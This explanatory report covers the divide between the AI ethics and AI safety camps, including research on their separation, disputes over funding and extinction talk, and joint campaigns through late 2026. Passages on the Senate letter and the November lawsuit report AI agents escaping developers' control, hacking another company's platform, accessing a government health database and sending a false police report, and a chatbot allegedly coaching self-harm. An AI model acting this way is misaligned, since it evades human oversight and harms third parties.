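Roytburg and Miller measured the division through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if they came from both. The researchers classified authors by the same method and analysed the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

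They found that 83.1 percent of the links between co-authors stayed within a camp. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. Both are lower than the overall figure, probably because each link between the camps counts in both camps' totals. Out of every 100 links, about 47 would then join two safety authors, 36 two ethics authors and 17 one of each.

That leaves no room for mixed authors, who had used both camps' vocabulary and made up 51 percent of the people analysed, so the headline figure seems to describe only links among people who had stayed in one camp. Those people were clearly separated, since only about half of their links would have stayed within a camp if they had chosen partners at random. But the figure gives little information about the mixed authors.

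Roytburg and Miller also report that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps, but their detailed results give the figure for authors rather than papers. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety author to each ethics author, and found that the best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the chains.

Contact between the camps depends on a few people, and the researchers conclude that this makes it fragile. But this is only weak evidence of a special problem between safety and ethics, because a few prolific authors hold most research networks together. When the researchers shuffled the camp labels at random and left the links alone, the top 5 percent of authors still accounted for 86.4 percent of the contact between the camps. When they instead rearranged the links at random, keeping the number each author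 had, the figure was 77 percent.

Their other measure of distance also gave mixed results. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, fewer than the 21.5 percent expected by chance. But such chains connected only 15 percent of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

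Sorting by keywords adds errors. In a trial, the keywords wrongly flagged 41 percent of unrelated papers as safety and 56 percent as ethics. The language model removed most of these, but each paper's camp still depended on its keywords. "Explainability" was on the safety list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could count towards safety. "AI regulation" was on the ethics list, so a paper about regulating AI to prevent a catastrophe could count towards ethics.

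Co-authorship is also a poor measure of political agreement. People mostly write papers with colleagues and students, and two researchers who have never met can support the same bill. The conference papers leave out campaigners, lawyers and most of the people who lobby on AI.

### Do the two fields discuss each other's work?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers in AI ethics and AI safety discuss the other field. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They used the scores to sort the papers into their four modes.

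| Mode | Engages with the other field | Combines the two fields' ideas | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | No | No | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | No | Yes | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, although only 32 papers in all did so. Some argued that people who fear losing control over AI assume systems work much better than they do.

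Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone who writes about the inner workings of a language model may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's on engagement, and less on integration. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

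AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study how to explain an AI system's decisions, whether tests of AI measure what they are meant to measure, how to prevent misuse and how to teach a system human values, but they often have different aims. On governance, for example, ethics researchers mostly ask who is liable for harm, while safety researchers ask how to keep a system reliable throughout its use.

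Bridging papers were more likely than disengaged ones to discuss values, such as whose preferences a system should follow. About 31 percent of them dealt with moral reasoning, compared with about 10 percent of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness, or making systems hard to trick or break, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Yet the two fields' goals can conflict in work on technical safeguards. For example, methods that reduce a model's toxic language have also biased its predictions against marginalised groups.

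### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The most common charge against the safety camp, that it distracts from AI's present problems, predates the quarrel of 2023. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction. Its premises are that such talk has four effects on investors, companies and politicians, and that these effects distract from present harm. They doubt all four effects.

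| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Objection from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | Investment did soar, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry |
| It lets technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives owe their influence to wealth, and tobacco and energy executives had it while playing risks down |
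| It lets companies steer public debate towards the future | Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands, and frightening the public invites regulation |
| It turns lawmakers towards future AI | California and the Biden administration both acted on present harms such as deepfakes or bias |

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger of a technology can increase attention to others. They cite evidence that searches for AI ethics topics and funding for AI ethics organisations held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.

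The objections about cause and effect are strong, but Swoboda and colleagues make the critics' case harder to prove than it needs to be. A critic needs to show only that some money or lawmakers' time went to long-term risks when it would otherwise have gone to present harms, not that all four effects occurred. Growing interest in AI ethics doesn't rule this out, because it might otherwise have grown faster. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

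Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they were asked how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they answered all three questions.

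The catastrophe headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. Participants thought these harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

One result from the second experiment pointed the other way. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment, but that one included only Americans, while half the participants in the second were British.

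The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants could give every problem a high rating, but senators have to choose which hearings to hold, and foundations have to choose which groups to fund. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly argues that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage.

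Public attitudes give the safety camp a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not mobilised people for long, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this.

### AlgorithmWatch's case against long-term narratives

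In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, published a more philosophical version of the charge, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. They also object to treating superhuman AI as inevitable, because people who assume it is coming will ask only how to control it and not whether companies should build it.

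Loi and colleagues object mainly to the arithmetic used to give long-term risks priority. If 10 trillion people could live in the future, a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 10 million lives, enough to outweigh almost any policy that helps people today. Loi and colleagues point out that the probabilities in such sums are experts' personal judgments, since nobody can observe how often superhuman AI destroys civilisations. They also say the method has no good way to count dignity or rights. In their view, the two camps can't have a real dialogue while one of them uses a method that always gives its own concern priority.

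This is a strong argument against letting such sums decide policy, but it doesn't apply to everyone in the safety camp. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to assume all safety researchers are committed longtermists. Many of them expect dangerous systems within a decade, so they can justify their concern by the danger to people already alive. Many also don't think the technology is inevitable. Those who signed the pause letter asked companies to choose not to build something.

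People who dismiss loss of control as too unlikely to affect policy are estimating its probability, just as people who give it a 5 percent chance are.

Loi and colleagues also argue that research on a distant catastrophe costs AI developers little, while rules on present harms would cost them money now. They may be right about research, but a ban on training larger models would cost developers far more than an audit for bias.

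### Who pays each camp?

The safety camp depends heavily on one donor. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had spent more than $530 million on risks from advanced AI by about the end of 2025, according to Justen. OpenAI has also run a grant programme for research on controlling superhuman systems since 2023. Several governments, companies and charities back Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI follow people's goals.

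AI ethics gets more of its money from older American foundations. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

Safety work has probably received more from donors, but these sums cover different years and kinds of work. They also leave out university salaries and what companies spend on their own researchers. The figures run only to 2025, so they are a rough guide to funding in 2026.

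They also don't show that one camp took money from the other. Open Philanthropy started out funding work on global poverty, so if it had stayed out of AI safety, the money might have gone to poor countries rather than to research on bias. Funders can still steer a field through channelling, even when they take nothing from its rivals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not include funding in their study, and they list its effect on confrontation and bridging as an open question.

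Loi and colleagues report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that Open Philanthropy had access to an influential office, but not that the senator neglected present harms as a result.

### What if the developers are part of the camp?

AI developers employ many safety researchers, and some developers began within the safety camp. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major funding. In 2021 seven senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough.

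The camp's largest donor has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. In early 2025 he reportedly moved his stake, by then worth more than $500 million, into a separate nonprofit vehicle. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to one of Anthropic's founders and joined the company in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Justen, who describes these ties, discloses that Coefficient Giving funds the journalism centre where he works.

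These ties make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a safety proposal is meant to restrain the industry or to help one company. They don't show that the people involved are insincere, and people in the ethics camp have worked at tech companies too. Crawford was at Microsoft when she called superintelligence a distraction, and Gebru researched bias at Google until it fired her.

### Stopping or continuing safely

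The safety camp is itself divided over whether anyone should build more powerful AI now. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was not enough and that "we need to shut it all down". He believes any superhuman system built with current methods would be uncontrollable and kill everyone. Many who agree with him consider Anthropic hypocritical for building the technology it warns about.

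The other side, which includes many people close to Open Philanthropy, thinks a cautious company can do more good by staying among the leaders. It can study the most capable models directly, adopt safety commitments that pressure competitors, and warn governments if something goes wrong.

The disagreement partly depends on what would happen if the cautious company stopped. The world would lose a careful developer and gain little if competitors continued at the same speed, but stopping could reduce the danger if the company's presence makes the others go faster or makes developing AI look respectable. The disagreement also depends on whether researchers can learn to control advanced systems by studying weaker ones. Nobody can test these questions without taking some of the risk in dispute.

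People who want to stop building such systems may therefore be closer to critics such as AlgorithmWatch than to safety researchers at a leading laboratory on whether to build them at all. AlgorithmWatch wants citizens and governments to be able to refuse a technology, though its reasons are different from theirs.

### Proposals for bringing the camps together

Researchers were trying to reconcile the camps well before 2023. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) suggested dividing the field instead between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society, which could put both camps on the same side. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that the two sets of problems have many connections, so researchers in each field have good reasons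 to take the other's work seriously.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes one link between present harms and long-term risks, in which existing AI systems make other global dangers worse. On this view, someone who cares only about extinction still has reason to care about what present systems do.

Stix and Maas thought the camps differ over how much uncertainty is acceptable before acting, and over whether today's failures are small versions of later ones. Their proposed "incompletely theorized agreement" would leave such questions open. They cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what agreements of this kind have made possible. They wanted the camps to start soon, before policymakers and interest groups formed fixed ideas about AI.

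Such an agreement works best when both camps want the same action. It helps less when one camp's safeguard weakens the other's, as with the toxic-language filters. For such cases, Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests that would require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safety rules and to treat different groups fairly. Developers then couldn't improve one result by worsening the other without anyone noticing.

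Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to require joint work. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was set up to include both fields, but they note that even its call for papers put the two fields' topics on separate tracks.

Bristow and colleagues suggest testing disputed claims where possible, as Hoes and Gilardi later did, and encouraging people to say publicly when the other camp is right. They acknowledge that some researchers reject any attempt to bridge the two camps. Others in the ethics camp would welcome it only if safety researchers admitted that talk of extinction helps technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

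## When have the AI camps acted together, and on what?

Campaigners from both camps began to support some of the same measures while researchers were still debating how to reconcile AI ethics and AI safety. In 2024 a few of them backed the same California bill, and by late 2026 they had written joint letters, set up a coalition with its own staff and gone to court together. Most of the participating near-term-harm groups work on labour, consumer protection or child safety, and few came from AI ethics research.

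### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to check whether such a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and keep a way to shut it down.

The bill had three sponsors. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction. Another was Economic Security California Action, which worked on economic inequality. The bill would also have started work on a public computing cluster. The third sponsor was Encode Justice, now Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail in California with computer-generated risk scores. Encode had started with the ethics camp's main concern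 and later took up the safety camp's. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women later urged the governor to sign the bill.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but the legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that rules based on a model's size could give people "a false sense of security" and that the bill applied regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Many AI ethics researchers would agree that harm depends on how people use a system, but the companies' lobbying may have influenced the veto more than this argument did. In the month before the veto, Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills, including laws on deepfakes and on digital copies of actors. The long-term-risk camp therefore lost its main bill in a year when the near-term-harm camp got several laws. SB 53, a narrower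 successor to the vetoed bill, became law a year later with two of the same sponsors.

### The fight over state laws in 2025

Both camps opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a version of the tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban would have suspended existing laws on deepfakes and automated hiring, and blocked the state rules on advanced models that safety groups wanted.

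More than 100 organisations, including the Southern Poverty Law Center and a union of Google workers, objected to the ban in a letter organised by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. Common Sense Media, which works on children's use of technology, also opposed it, as did Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group concerned with advanced AI. All of these groups could support removing the ban, whatever they thought of superhuman AI.

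Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a version that might have split the opposition. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers, but only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety advocates thought this condition made the exemption nearly worthless. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

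The campaigners had less influence than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the deal had collapsed, and many Republican governors and state attorneys general had opposed it as an intrusion on the states. Still, the groups had stayed together when some were offered an exemption.

The ban's supporters tried again that autumn, but Congress left the ban out of the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. According to the Lawyers' Committee (2025), one of the groups involved, civil rights organisations protested the next day that the order tried to stop states from protecting their residents. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so anyone who wanted full preemption still needed Congress.

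### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The safety camp began the next joint effort. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its signers ranged from the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. On 4 March 2026 the institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a much broader list of 33 principles. According to the institute's Hardin (2026) in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, supporters had drafted the principles at several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, helped coordinate the project, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

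The signers from the long-term-risk camp included the institute, Pause AI and ControlAI. Those from the near-term-harm camp included the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen and several parents' organisations. Individual signers included Megan Garcia, who had sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son's death, and Beatrice Fihn, who had led ICAN when it won the Nobel Peace Prize.

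The principles give each camp something it wanted. Companies could not develop superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it was safe, and could not build systems that resist being shut down. Before release, chatbots would have to pass tests for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and executives could face criminal penalties for certain harms to children. Several principles, including legal liability for developers, would serve both camps.

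None of the Declaration's 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, the subjects for which AI ethics first became known. The principles also omit the energy and water that data centres use, and payment for the artists and writers whose work companies use to train AI. Conservatives and progressives could both object to the near-term harms that the Declaration does cover, such as addictive chatbots and damage to family life. Leaving out racial bias may have helped attract conservative signers, though there is no public record of why the drafters left it out.

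The list of signers names more than 200 organisations, but its length is a poor measure of support. Some organisations appear twice, and a photography business and a travel agency count the same as the teachers' union. Some support was also conditional. Project Liberty Institute, which wants people to have more control over their data, signed with a note that parts of the text on liability and competition needed more work.

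The institute had also been advertising these ideas to voters since February, when it started Protect What's Human, a campaign of up to $8 million in five states. Much of the institute's money comes from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made a donation valued at about $665 million in 2021. Ekō, which runs online petitions against large companies, set out to collect a million signatures for the Declaration. Its petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, emphasizes billionaires, spying and disinformation more than loss of control.

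In a poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with the Declaration, 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe. Such polls show that each principle is popular on its own, but not which one supporters would give up to get another into law.

### A coalition with its own staff

More than 50 organisations launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition on 15 September 2026, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Unlike the Declaration, the coalition has a chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, and an executive director, Lara Galinsky. Its other founders are Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Max Henderson of Ergo Impact and Frank McCourt, the billionaire behind Project Liberty. Members plan to test campaign messages, design AI systems they consider safe and fair, and coordinate policy work in the states,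 in Washington and abroad.

The coalition's members include AI Safety Asia, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and policy institutes such as the Atlantic Council. It is unclear who funds it or how large its budget is. However, the three founders' organisations sit on its steering committee with Mila, the Quebec AI research institute, and Omidyar Network, a funder created by eBay's founder, so several of the people directing the coalition also control large budgets.

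Omidyar Network also belongs to Humanity AI, a $500 million effort by foundations that want the public to have more say over AI (Pollard, *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*). Money for the two camps has mostly come from different donors, so Omidyar is an unusual link between them. A funder with partners in both networks could pay for joint projects, though Omidyar's seat on the committee doesn't show that it has done so.

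### The letter to the Senate

The day after the coalition's launch, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate, which was working on a national framework for AI. About eight were mainly concerned with advanced AI, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The others included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. No unions or AI ethics research institutes signed the letter.

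That summer, groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their developers' control, and several whistleblowers had come forward. The signers wrote that the most advanced systems posed "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They wanted binding government safety standards, independent evaluations of both the models and how companies develop them, and federal rules that set a minimum states could exceed.

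Safety groups gained the most from the text. It put their main concern first, and organisations that senators knew from work on product safety or elections had now signed a statement that AI might threaten human existence, though a 2023 editorial in *Nature* had called such warnings "fearmongering".

The other groups mainly gained protection for existing state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and automated decisions, which would survive if states kept the right to go further than Congress. The letter mentioned new child-safety rules for chatbots only near the end, in a sentence on other measures that deserved attention, and it didn't mention discrimination or jobs. But these groups gave up very little by signing, since they could still lobby for chatbot rules separately. Binding standards would also limit the power of companies they had fought for years.

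Campaigners also pressed candidates. In October, a group called Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Two weeks later, a youth-led group published a platform that combined preventing catastrophe with protection from digital fakes and the right of states to pass their own laws (Gold, 2026, *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*). Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Congress had still not regulated advanced AI when Swenson (2026) published *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, so the warning had no visible result by then.

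### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November four nonprofits, three of which had signed the Declaration, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, while The Alliance for Secure AI is mainly concerned with advanced systems. Their lawyers included Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which had also signed the Declaration.

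Four nonprofits asked a court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the filing, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). They also wanted to bar AI systems from directing research into more capable AI.

No law plainly forbids building such systems, so the plaintiffs relied on California's Unfair Competition Law. It prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and a court can treat a breach of some other law as a breach of this one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

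- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that endangers a community's health or interferes with its use of property. People have traditionally used nuisance law against things like smoke and polluted water. Here the property includes computer systems that AI agents might break into.

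As in the early DDT cases, the plaintiffs must show they have standing to sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. According to Swenson, the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so standing may be one of the easier parts of the case.

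The complaint opens with past incidents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's online platform, which OpenAI discovered only days later. The plaintiffs also cite agents that gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Loss of control over AI had been the standard example of a future danger, but these smaller incidents have identifiable victims, which gave a consumer group and a child-safety group a more direct reason to join a case about catastrophic risk.

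The plaintiffs then argue that worse harm is coming, mostly by quoting the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Such quotations are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but weaker evidence of how large it is, because Amodei's figure is a personal judgement.

Hetzscholdt thinks the groups have strong evidence that advanced AI has serious control problems but will find it much harder to show that a court may stop a whole category of development. A judge would also have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, and the companies can argue that such decisions belong to legislators. By the day after the filing, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

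State governments have brought cases that join the two camps' concerns more closely, using evidence from people who say a chatbot has hurt them to argue for limits on future systems. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of harming children, and in September asked the judge to bar new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states sought financial penalties and an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI could ensure that such AI followed human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

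The Future of Life Institute had also begun working on present harms in Florida. In March it agreed to help state agencies train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions, according to a list of its announcements published with Hardin's release.

### Who stayed out, and why?

The AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), two leading AI ethics organisations, did not sign the September letter or join the lawsuit. Neither was on the Declaration's list of signers in May 2026. They don't appear to have given a public reason.

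One possible explanation is that the Declaration leaves out discrimination. Another is that signing meant appearing beside Bannon and several religious conservative groups, at the invitation of the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, which Gebru had publicly criticised. Still, Meredith Whittaker, who comes from that background, signed as an individual. She co-founded AI Now and now runs the Signal Foundation.

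In July 2025 the AI Now Institute also helped to organise an alliance behind the People's AI Action Plan, a reply to the Trump administration's plan to speed up AI development. The institute lists DAIR, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, disability rights lawyers and environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth among the signers. The signers objected that technology and oil companies were writing the rules for AI at the expense of workers and communities.

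The two networks share some members. Demand Progress's education fund and the Economic Security Project signed both the AI Now plan and the Declaration, and their lobbying arms signed the Senate letter. Ekō signed the plan and ran the petition for the Declaration. These groups are well placed to bring the two sides into discussion, but this overlap doesn't show that they have done so.

The American Federation of Teachers has also worked with both sides. In 2025 it joined AI Now in a complaint about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as licensed therapists, according to the Consumer Federation of America, which took part. The groups sent the complaint to regulators in all 50 states. The following year the union signed the Declaration, which says that AI should not claim to be a professional. AI Now and the Future of Life Institute therefore pursued the same aim in parallel,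 through separate alliances.

### Stopping AI, data centres and state laws

Campaigners have cooperated most easily when they didn't have to agree on how far to restrict AI. The September letter would let development continue under binding rules. The Declaration would prohibit superintelligence for now, and the lawsuit would freeze all more capable models at the five companies. Only two of the letter's 20 signers, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, were among the plaintiffs. Some of the other signers may oppose a freeze, while others may have lacked the money, suitable lawyers or a claim to standing.

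The camps have not campaigned together for a halt to data centre construction, though it could serve both. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for one, mainly because of data centres' electricity and water use and their effect on household bills. A halt would also slow the training of larger models, which part of the safety camp wants. But it would apply equally to centres that serve ordinary websites and those that train the most advanced AI, and many safety groups would rather regulate the models. Construction unions also have members who work on these sites. Neither the Declaration nor the September letter mentions data centres.

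The most serious disagreement could be over whether to accept a federal law that overrides state laws. If it set strict rules for the most advanced models, such a law might give safety groups most of what they want, but groups concerned with present harms could lose state laws they had already won on chatbots, deepfakes or hiring.

A version of this trade became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on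 state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The dispute set safety advocates against a company that had grown out of their own camp. It is limited evidence that they would protect other groups' state laws, because they also thought the bill did too little about catastrophic risk. A harder test would be a bill that set strong federal rules but still removed the states' powers. The signers of the September letter opposed such a bill on paper by asking for a federal minimum. But they warned specifically against giving up strong state laws for "weaker federal standards", so there is some doubt about what each signer would do if the federal standards were strong.

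### From signing letters to working together

Organisations show more cooperation by working together repeatedly than by signing the same letter, especially when the work requires money or staff. Signing a letter can take a few hours, and the signers may never speak to each other. Half of the 20 groups on the September letter had also signed the Declaration, themselves or through a sister organisation. The table shows where some of the main organisations took part.

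| Organisation | Main concern | Declaration | Senate letter | November lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Consumer protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Advanced AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heat Initiative | Child safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Extreme risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Institute for Family Studies | Family life | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common Sense Media | Children and technology | No | Yes | No |
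| American Federation of Teachers | Labour and schools | Yes | No | No |
| Pause AI | Stopping advanced AI | Yes | No | No |
| AI Now Institute | Corporate power and social harms | No | No | No |
| DAIR | Social harms of AI | No | No | No |

Public Citizen fits the finding that groups with a wide range of concerns make alliances more easily. Besides technology, it works on medicines, trade, climate and corporate power, according to the website that carries its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). It could join a case about catastrophic AI risk without changing its purpose of restraining large companies.

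The lawsuit is the clearest case of pooled effort, since the plaintiffs share lawyers and a legal claim and could be in court for years. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has staff and a work plan, but it was less than three months old in early December 2026, so it was too early to tell whether its members would compromise when their priorities conflicted. The defence of state laws has lasted longest, from the spring of 2025 to the September letter, though different groups took part at different times.

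On the outcome scale, the safety camp and a large part of the near-term-harm camp were running a joint campaign by December 2026, for binding rules on AI companies and against broad preemption. The safety camp and the best-known AI ethics institutes were still mostly working in parallel. The two sides quarrelled openly in 2023, but neither had since made a serious effort to defeat a law the other was trying to pass.
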